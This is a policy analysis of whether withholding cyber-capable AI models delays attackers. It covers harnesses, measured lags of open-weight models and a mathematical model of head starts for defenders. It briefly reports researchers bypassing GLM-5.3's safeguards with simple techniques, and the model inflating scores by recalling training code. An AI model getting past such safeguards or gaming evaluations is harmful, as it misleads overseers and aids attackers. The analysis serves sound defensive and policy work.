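Harnesses seem to help weaker models most when a task can be broken into steps that the model can manage and a program can check. Finding a flaw is often such a task, because a crash confirms the flaw. A long exploit may still include a step that the weaker model can't perform with any harness. The evidence on harnesses therefore gives more reason to doubt that restricting access to models can contain the ability to find flaws than that it can contain the ability to exploit them.

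### Expertise and computing power

Even if a good harness can replace part of a model's ability, most attackers might be unable to build one. Riegler and colleagues consider this objection to their own argument. Their pipeline took months to design and required detailed knowledge of types of flaws, and without the pipeline the small model triggered none. On this view, restricting access to frontier models still limits the typical attacker, who lacks the skill to do without one.

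One of their two replies is that policy on offensive AI is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build harnesses or hire people to do it. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's case for restriction also included a skill barrier against everyone else.

The other reply is that a harness stops being scarce once somebody publishes it, and the evidence for this is stronger. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports on twelve harnesses for finding vulnerabilities, including ones from Visa and Cisco, whose source code or instructions could be examined by October 2026. An attacker may not need a specialised harness. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran the same mid-strength model in five harnesses on 33 hacking exercises. The harnesses each solved between 7 and 15, and the two that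 tied for first were built on Claude Code and Codex, general programming tools that anyone can download.

Those numbers probably exaggerate how much the choice of harness matters for the best models. The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, chose a mid-strength model because a frontier model would have solved the easier exercises in any harness. The harness that came last also had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per exercise. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that building a competent harness requires rare expertise.

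Wang and colleagues' work further weakens the objection because no expert wrote their playbooks. Developing two of them, one with GLM 5.1 and one with a closed OpenAI model, cost about $1,400 in subscriptions. Someone with modest skill could use the finished playbooks, although it took a research team to set up the learning process.

Finding and proving flaws takes more expertise when the source code is secret. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents came close to specialised ones at finding flaws in commercial Windows software but struggled to prove that the flaws were real. They became competitive only after the researchers gave them 8,700 lines of purpose-built tools for examining and debugging programs. Such tools can also spread, but until they do, professional teams have an advantage.

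Computing power is harder to share than software. An attacker can copy a harness for free but must pay for every run, which costs from about $30 for one of Provos's investigations to tens of thousands of dollars for a search like the one in Chrome. Restricting the model probably has little effect on an organised group that wants to find flaws in ordinary software. It is more likely to hinder a poorer attacker who wants a working exploit for a well-defended target.

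### What developers can't measure in advance

Harnesses also provide one of the better arguments for restriction. A developer's test shows only what its staff got out of the model with their prompts, tools and budget, and someone with a better harness may get more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with a light setup and 62.2% with a more thorough one. A developer that relied on the first figure to decide that the model was safe to release would have underestimated what it could do by almost half.

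Riegler and colleagues accept this as the best case for access restriction and consider restrictions on models necessary but insufficient. If a developer can't establish an upper limit on what others will get a model to do, it is reasonable to start with few users. With a closed model, the developer can watch what those users achieve and widen access later.

One weakness of this argument is that it applies to every model. No developer knows the upper limit of what its systems can do, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide which ones to hold back. A developer also needs some positive evidence of danger, such as the exploits that Mythos Preview built in tests.

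Both restricted and public models have unmeasured abilities. The models that attackers can already download may do more in a new harness than anyone has recorded, as Kimi K2.5 did in Chrome. Marginal uplift is the difference between the measured abilities of the restricted and public models. Both measurements are probably too low, and a better harness could make the difference larger or smaller. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by letting outside testers try the restricted model and the best public ones in the same harness with the same budget. Caution about unmeasured abilities therefore justifies limiting access during that testing, but gives less support to a restriction that continues after the results are in.

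## How far open-weight models lag, and how the lag is measured

Researchers usually test the second premise, that substitutes arrive slowly, by measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models. For cyber ability, most estimates made in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

### How researchers calculate a lag

To measure the lag, a researcher finds the earliest closed model that did as well as an open-weight model on the same tests, then counts the time between their release dates. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in general ability this way in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026.

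By 3 December the figure had risen to 93 days, although neither model had changed. This is how far the best free model was behind the frontier, and it grows every day until someone releases a better free model. The public waited 64 days for a free equivalent of Fable 5.1. This lag at release is more useful for judging a restriction, because the head start ends when attackers can download a substitute.

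The result also depends on which closed models count. Raschka counted only those that anyone could use and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That rule would exclude Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model had equalled it at the end of August 2026, the lag would be almost five months counted from 7 April, when the Glasswing partners got access, but less than three counted from 9 June, when the public got Fable 5. The April date is the right one for the defenders in Glasswing.

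The lag in general ability is only a rough guide to the lag in hacking ability. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average in general ability since January 2026, a shorter lag than it estimated for cyber ability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models from last summer, are a clearer example. They tied on a leading index of general ability, but GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a test of exploit building and Kimi K3 scored 32%.

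### Four to seven months in mid-2026

The most careful measurement of the lag in cyber ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both open-weight models from Chinese companies.

AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, simulated networks that include The Last Ones.

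| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.3‑Codex | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | none; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The size of the change is uncertain because the 2026 results cover only two models.

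*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also matched the model's cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI combined its tests with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model at the same time, so that models can be compared even if they have not all taken the same tests. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%.

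The longer lag on The Last Ones is harder to interpret. A simulated intrusion resembles a real one more than a set of short exercises does, but AISI gave this result less weight because it had only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. If planning was the problem, a harness that keeps notes and divides up the work might get the model further. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the true lag a little shorter.

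The lag may also be longer for newer models. Both open-weight models were matched with closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those gains, so the four-month lag between a February closed model and its open-weight equivalent in June may not hold for the April models.

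Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could pay for about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help only on tasks that the model can solve at least occasionally. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ.

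### Kimi K3 and the last stage of an exploit

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model gets the vulnerable code and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for the abilities it achieves, out of 16 ranked from weakest to strongest. The lowest involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and higher ones involve reading and writing memory at will. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker make the program run any instructions they like. The score is the share of all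 available points that the model earns.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But a model can earn many points without finishing an exploit, and partial progress is of little use to an attacker who needs to take over a browser. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier on The Last Ones than GLM-5.2 did. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

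Kimi K3's lag in these results depends on the measure, so choosing only one can make open-weight models look more dangerous or more harmless. Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Opus 4.6, which puts it between five and six months behind. It was less than four months behind in finishing The Last Ones at least once, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. It had not caught up with the leading models in arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so that lag can't yet be calculated.

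The estimate based on a single completed attack is the least reliable of the three. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

### Has GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview?

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but, unusually for an open-weight developer, held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The delay therefore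 gave a few defenders only a short head start before the full model was available to everyone.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the model by further training GLM-5.2 without changing its architecture. In Z.ai's own tests, this raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those of AISI and CAISI, which makes the new figure more credible. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code.

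Some observers concluded that a freely available model had matched Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, judged that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he quoted that judgement and largely stood by the essay it came from, though he added that he is not a cyber expert. Anthropic made a similar claim in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which says that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

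The result is less dramatic on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GLM-5.3 at 160 points, between GPT‑5.4 at 157 and GPT‑5.5 at 162. Mythos Preview has 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra, have 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its headline on this comparison.

The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Lambert and Anthropic were referring to a threshold, the ability to build a complete and sophisticated exploit without human help. A model can cross that threshold and still succeed less often, or on fewer targets, than the first model to cross it, and an index counts those failures.

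The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. But Epoch AI already suspected in June that the best models were scoring about as high as CyberGym's faulty tasks allow. If so, the two models could differ in ability and still get similar scores.

Mythos Preview still leads GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, probably by more than the roughly three points between their published scores. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. However, Z.ai's table also lists Mythos 5 at 78.0%, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Mythos Preview would therefore probably have scored well above 57.2% under the conditions behind Z.ai's table.

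Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months also needs correcting before it can be compared with AISI's, because Epoch counted back from its publication in October rather than from the release of the weights, which Z.ai had planned for about the end of August. GLM-5.3 scored above a closed model from March and below one from April, so the lag is four to six months when counted from the planned release, as in AISI's method. Epoch's later figure is therefore not evidence that the gap had widened again since July. Epoch also cautions that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

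Newer tests of GLM-5.3 give good support to the claim that attackers can now download a model comparable to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before the repaired browser reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. According to Lambert, one of the exploits let a website copy files from any visitor's computer. By contrast, in Anthropic's N-day study, Mythos Preview had attacked only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's defences.

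The support is weaker for whole intrusions. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that require a model to plan an attack and carry out several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Its average success rate could therefore have been at most 23% (3 out of 13). Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% on the same benchmark, according to scores collected by Epoch AI, and Opus 4.8 averaged 16.6%. GLM-5.3 therefore fell short of Mythos Preview on this benchmark, unless the scenarios changed between the tests.

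Irregular also found that models' memory of code from training inflates their scores for finding flaws. It inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled parts of the code from its training. A model that remembers the original can spot the altered lines by comparison, which does not work for a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so their scores are also inflated, and nobody knows whether the effect makes the lag look longer or shorter.

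GLM-5.3 is more useful to attackers than its rank suggests, because the ranking doesn't account for the closed models' outer safeguards. AISI and CAISI turn these off before measuring ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past them. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, and the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a commercial interest in that comparison. Even better refusal training would not stop someone who can modify GLM-5.3's weights. For an attacker without vetted access, an open-weight model may therefore be the most useful one available, even when several public models score higher.

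### What a few months amount to

A lag in months can be turned into a difference in ability if one knows how fast ability is growing. AISI has estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every 4.7 months. If both kinds of model improve at that rate, then

closed model's task length ÷ open-weight model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)

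If open-weight models lag by 4 months, the best closed models can manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can. For a lag of 7 months, the ratio is about 2.8. When the best closed models can manage tasks that take an expert 10 hours, open-weight models would manage tasks of 5.5 hours with the shorter lag and 3.6 hours with the longer one.

If the lag is constant, the ratio between the closed and open-weight models' figures stays the same, but the difference in hours grows. With a lag of 4 months, the closed model starts at 10 hours and the open-weight model at 5.5, a lead of 4.5 hours. After another 4.7 months both figures have doubled, to 20 and 11, and the lead is about 9 hours. Someone who plots the two lines will see them moving apart and may conclude that open-weight models are falling further behind, even though the lag in months hasn't changed.

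The lag in months matters more for a restriction than the difference in the length of tasks that closed and open-weight models can do. If only a closed model can do a 10-hour task today, an open-weight model will be able to do it in four months, however far closed models have advanced by then. The growing difference in task length does help defenders who keep access to the newest closed models, because they can look for flaws that attackers' models can't yet find, but it doesn't give them more time before attackers gain any particular ability.

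By the same arithmetic, the narrowing that AISI found could simply reflect faster progress by open and closed models alike. Suppose ability doubles every 8 months and open models lag by 8 months, so that closed models can do tasks twice as long as open models can. If the doubling time and the lag both fall to 4 months, closed models can still do tasks twice as long. A shorter lag gives defenders less time, whatever the cause.

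The formula assumes smooth progress, but Mythos Preview was a jump. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they would have equalled Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came within five points of it on Epoch's index in under half that time. This is only one case, but it suggests that a large jump by one company doesn't give defenders a correspondingly long head start.

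### How others catch up

A rival laboratory has been the quickest source of a substitute. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On CAISI's difficult capture-the-flag exercises, GPT‑5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview clearly led on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%. By late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), an updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

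Anthropic's restriction could not slow OpenAI, which did not need access to Mythos Preview to train its own model. One company's restriction therefore works only while its closest competitors keep similar rules. Z.ai kept its restriction for two weeks.

An access restriction has more effect on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a large number of outputs from a stronger one. When only about fifty institutions have access, a competitor can hardly collect that many outputs unnoticed, and monitoring can catch suspicious accounts even after a wider release. The protection is incomplete once a company sells a safeguarded version to the public. The safeguards may withhold exploits, but a competitor can still collect the model's ordinary programming work and use it to train programming skills that hacking also requires.

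A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1, another Z.ai model, as an example. If Lebovic is right, restricting access to outputs matters more than the memorandum implies, because distillation can produce better copies than the memorandum described.

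Theft would shorten the lag more than anything else. A spy or intruder who copied the weights of a restricted model would have the model itself, possibly before any customer did. Rules about who may use the service do little to prevent theft, because the weights are on the developer's servers however many customers the developer has. Limited release may reduce the risk slightly if fewer data centres hold a copy. Otherwise, protection depends on the developer's computer security and its checks on staff.

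Independent research is the route to offensive cyber capability that access restrictions can't block, and GLM-5.3 shows how productive it may be. Z.ai gave the model tasks in simulated workspaces, deliberately including tasks in finding security flaws, and rewarded it when a separate grader accepted the result. Exploit development suits this training well because a program can check whether an attack worked, and no stronger model has to supply the answer. The model's ability to build exploits rose more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't rule out that distillation contributed.

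Independent research needs computing power. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. Limits on chip sales might slow a developer in that position. Restricting who may use Claude or GPT would slow it only if it also relied on those models' outputs. US companies also release open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the best of these by Raschka's count, was 175 days behind the closed frontier in general ability when its weights came out on 1 December. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, attackers would still have a free model about six months behind the frontier by that measure.

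## What a head start is worth: a model of delay

The value of a lag of several months depends on who has to wait for a substitute and how much defenders repair before the wait ends. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models both mathematically. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, so a company can't use it to calculate how long to withhold an AI model, but can use it to identify the facts that the decision depends on.

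### The four groups and their waiting times

The model begins with a laboratory that has trained an AI useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory's release decision affects four groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if the laboratory refuses them access. Opportunistic attackers lack the skill or money for that and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Selected defenders receive the AI first but need time to turn it into working protection. Ordinary defenders, the many maintainers and organisations outside the selected group, have to look for a substitute, like the sophisticated attackers.

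| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute | 0.95 a year |
| λD | Rate at which ordinary defenders obtain one | 0.70 a year |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders deploy protection | 2.50 a year |
| τ | Length of the window in which only selected defenders have the model | up to 2 years |
| ρ | Discount rate, which gives later years less weight | 0.35 a year |

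Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at random, so the chance of getting one tomorrow is the same however long someone has already waited. Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, so if substitutes arrive at a rate of 2 a year, the average wait is half a year.

An attacker may have several routes to a substitute, including theft, distillation, a rival's release and access bought through an intermediary. If the routes are independent, λS is the sum of their rates. For example, if an attacker could expect usable open-weight models at a rate of 1 a year and stolen or resold ones at the same rate, λS would be 2 a year.

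λS also depends on the task. Open-weight models and better harnesses have helped more with finding flaws than with exploiting them, so λS is probably higher for finding flaws, and a restriction could fail for one task while still working for the other.

### When restriction delays defenders more than attackers

The first result compares how much access attackers and ordinary defenders have while the laboratory withholds its model. Someone who gets a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. At a discount rate ρ, a year of access that starts t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as one that starts today. The total weighted access after T is therefore e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ.

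T is random, so the next step is to average over it. Discounting at rate ρ has the same effect as supposing that the whole situation might end at random at rate ρ. Access then has value only if the substitute arrives before the end. When two random events compete, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which here is λ ÷ (λ + ρ). The average discounted access is therefore

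A = (1 ÷ ρ) × λ ÷ (λ + ρ)

This increases with λ. Sophisticated attackers therefore get more discounted access than ordinary defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

With the baseline values, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. If the laboratory released the model at once, each would get 2.86. The restriction therefore delays both groups, but defenders lose more access (0.95 discounted years) than attackers (0.77).

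It is unclear whether λS is greater than λD. Both groups can download an open-weight model on the day it appears, but attackers can also steal or buy access in ways that a hospital or a volunteer maintainer would not consider. Defenders, however, can apply for vetted access, which raises λD if the checks are quick and the criteria broad. A company can therefore change how λD compares with λS by changing its admission rules, without doing anything about attackers.

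Even when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, releasing the model may not be better. Commey gives an example in which attackers obtain substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After one year, release would have added 0.68 units of expected capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders.

### The chance of using the window

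The second result is that the selected defenders' head start is useful only if they deploy protection before sophisticated attackers get a substitute and before a public release ends the window.

The calculation has two parts. Deployment and substitution together happen at a rate of μ + λS, so the chance that at least one of them happens within the window is 1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ). The chance that deployment comes first is μ ÷ (μ + λS), by the same rule for competing events. With random waiting times, which event comes first does not depend on when it comes, so the two chances can be multiplied:

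chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

If the window is half a year and substitutes arrive after six months on average, then τ = 0.5 and λS = 2. With μ = 2.5, deployment takes 4.8 months on average and the chance of success is 0.556 × 0.895, or about 0.50. With μ = 0.5, deployment takes two years on average and the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.713, or about 0.14.

Suppose instead that the substitute always arrives after exactly six months. The defenders then only have to deploy within six months, and their chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−0.5μ).

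| Average deployment time | Substitute arrives at random, after six months on average | Substitute arrives after exactly six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The average wait is six months in both columns, but random arrival lowers the chance of success by about a third. When arrival is random, 15% of substitutes come within the first month and 63% within six months. A few take more than a year, which brings the average up to six months, but waits that long don't help the selected defenders because the window has closed by then.

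Estimates of the lag for open-weight models mostly fall between four and seven months, which is closer to a fixed delay than to random arrival. Putting one of these estimates into a formula that assumes random arrival could therefore make a head start look less useful than it is. Theft or a rival's release is less predictable. GPT‑5.5, for example, matched Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks.

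A mixture of the two may be more realistic. If an open-weight model arrives after exactly six months, but attackers can also get a substitute earlier, at random, at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chances of success are about 0.65 and 0.20.

The speed of deployment matters much more than the pattern of arrival. In either column, moving from fast to slow defenders removes about 70% of the chance of success. A longer window does little to make up for slow deployment. With random arrival and μ = 2.5, doubling the window to a year raises the chance only from 0.50 to 0.55, while doubling the deployment rate raises it to 0.69.

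The model also treats deployment time as random, which matters most for the slow defenders. If every deployment took exactly two years, none would finish within six months, so the 0.14 and 0.22 come entirely from unusually fast deployments. If every deployment took exactly 4.8 months and the substitute took exactly six, all would succeed.

Nobody has measured μ for the selected defenders. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches. The rate may also fall as discoveries pile up. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations that can repair only a limited number of flaws at a time and sort them less well when overloaded, and finds that faster discovery alone is not enough to protect them. A restricted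 model that finds flaws very quickly could therefore reduce μ, on which the value of its head start depends.

### The point at which release beats control

Commey also asks when a laboratory should give up control and publish the weights. A simplified version of the model, in which harm is proportional to capability, has a clear threshold that can be written in terms of two quantities.

Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. After a public release they do all of it. Under permanent control they do only the share λS ÷ (λS + ρ), because they have to wait for a substitute. Control therefore prevents

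H × ρ ÷ (λS + ρ)

Let G be the net gain from all the other effects of release. It includes the protection that ordinary defenders produce with the model and benefits such as privacy and competition, minus the harm from opportunistic attackers and any irreversible losses. Release is better when G is larger than the harm that control prevents, which happens when λS is above

λS\* = ρ × (H ÷ G − 1)

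If G is half of H, the threshold is 0.35 a year at the baseline discount rate, and control is better only if substitutes take more than about 2.9 years to arrive on average. If G is a tenth of H, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and control is better if substitutes take more than about 3.8 months.

The threshold exists only when G is between zero and H. If G is negative, release does net harm even when sophisticated attackers already have an equivalent model, so control is better no matter how quickly substitutes arrive. If G is larger than H, release is better even if attackers could never have obtained a substitute.

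Opportunistic misuse is one reason G may be negative. People who could not have found a substitute gain almost the full capability from a public release, so their contribution to the harm hardly depends on λS. Safeguards built into an open-weight model can reduce this harm. Sophisticated users will remove them, but in the baseline the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. They also make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

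The other reason is that nobody can recall published weights, so Commey includes a one-time loss from releasing them, separate from everyday misuse. Controlled access can also cause such losses, for example if an intruder compromises the provider or a government takes over its decisions about access, but the baseline sets them to zero.

These two effects account for most of the case for permanent control when substitutes arrive quickly. With an average wait of six months and the baseline discount rate, control prevents only about 15% of H. This figure assumes that the danger from the model continues indefinitely. If most of the harm would come in the first few months, before defenders had patched the flaws the model can find, a delay would be worth more. A discount rate of 2 a year would represent a danger that fades this quickly, and control would then prevent half of H.

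### Four policies and no general winner

The full model compares permanent control with three kinds of release and lets harm grow faster than the attackers' advantage. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the severity of irreversible losses.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it is best |
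|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, especially when attackers find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | Higher misuse, when broad defensive access is still valuable | 31.3% |
| Permanent controlled access | Severe misuse and slow substitution | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

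These shares count points within ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges. Permanent control is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide, where it almost ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Either figure for control could mislead if quoted alone.

How the shares change within the original ranges is more informative. The share for permanent control rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of misuse levels to 38.2% in the highest. It changes less with the speed of attacker substitution relative to defender substitution, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. In this model, the number of new attackers a release would create matters more than how soon attackers will catch up, which is the focus of much of the public argument.

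At the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. This is not a recommendation for a window of that length, which is close to the two-year maximum that the delay model allows. The chance that protection arrives in time is 0.70 with a one-year window and rises only to 0.72 at 1.72 years. The time after the first year mainly postpones opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

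### What the economics of disclosure adds

Software security has faced a smaller version of this problem for decades. If a researcher publishes a new flaw immediately, attackers learn about it before a patch exists, but if the researcher stays silent, the vendor has little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a compromise in which a public body gives the vendor a protected period to release a patch. The best deadline in the model is long enough for the vendor to prepare the patch but short enough to make it act. The industry later settled on a deadline of about 90 days.

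The window for selected defenders has a similar structure. Their deployment corresponds to the vendor's patch, and an attacker obtaining a substitute corresponds to someone else discovering the same flaw. But in Arora and colleagues' model, the deadline also speeds up the repair, because the vendor knows publication is coming. Commey's model leaves this effect out, since μ stays the same however long the window is. A fixed date for public release might therefore help more than the formula suggests. The members of Project Glasswing had no such date in April, because Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally.

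A protected period also works best when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among open-source developers, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are now reported more than once. Another participant was tempted to treat every flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop keeping such flaws secret while developers prepare a patch. Dahlman (2026) objected in the same discussion that a flaw found by a small model on a desktop computer is different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Bagnall added that AI makes it easier to turn a published patch into an exploit, which is a reason for projects to release their fixes at the same time even if secrecy no longer works well.

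In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) responded to the same weakening of secrecy with a model in which the laboratory gives defenders a better AI instead of earlier information. The defender has to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI raises the chance that the step succeeds.

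In simulations, giving both sides Mythos Preview at once led to more attacks than giving both the much older GPT‑4o, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. For each new generation of models, giving the defender early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

This result is more favourable to head starts than Commey's. Much of the difference comes from Landolt and colleagues' assumption that the attacker can't get a substitute until the laboratory releases its model, which amounts to setting λS to zero during the window. If substitutes arrived at random after six months on average, there would be a 60% chance of one appearing within the 24 weeks. The success rates for each step are also uncertain, because an AI model, GPT‑5.1, estimated them by playing the roles of five security experts.

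### Publishing a flaw and publishing a capability

AI developers have borrowed from disclosure practice before. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT‑2, its text generator, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and published the weights 264 days after the announcement. Two master's students replicated the model to show that a malicious group could do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether publishing AI research is comparable to disclosing software flaws, and set out the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

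Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. The people who gain most are in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a publication but not to discover its contents themselves. A paper without code may help only fairly skilled attackers, while a ready-made tool can also help people with almost no skill. Publishing the weights of a model that writes and tests exploits by itself is closer to publishing a tool, which is why opportunistic misuse has so much influence in Commey's results.

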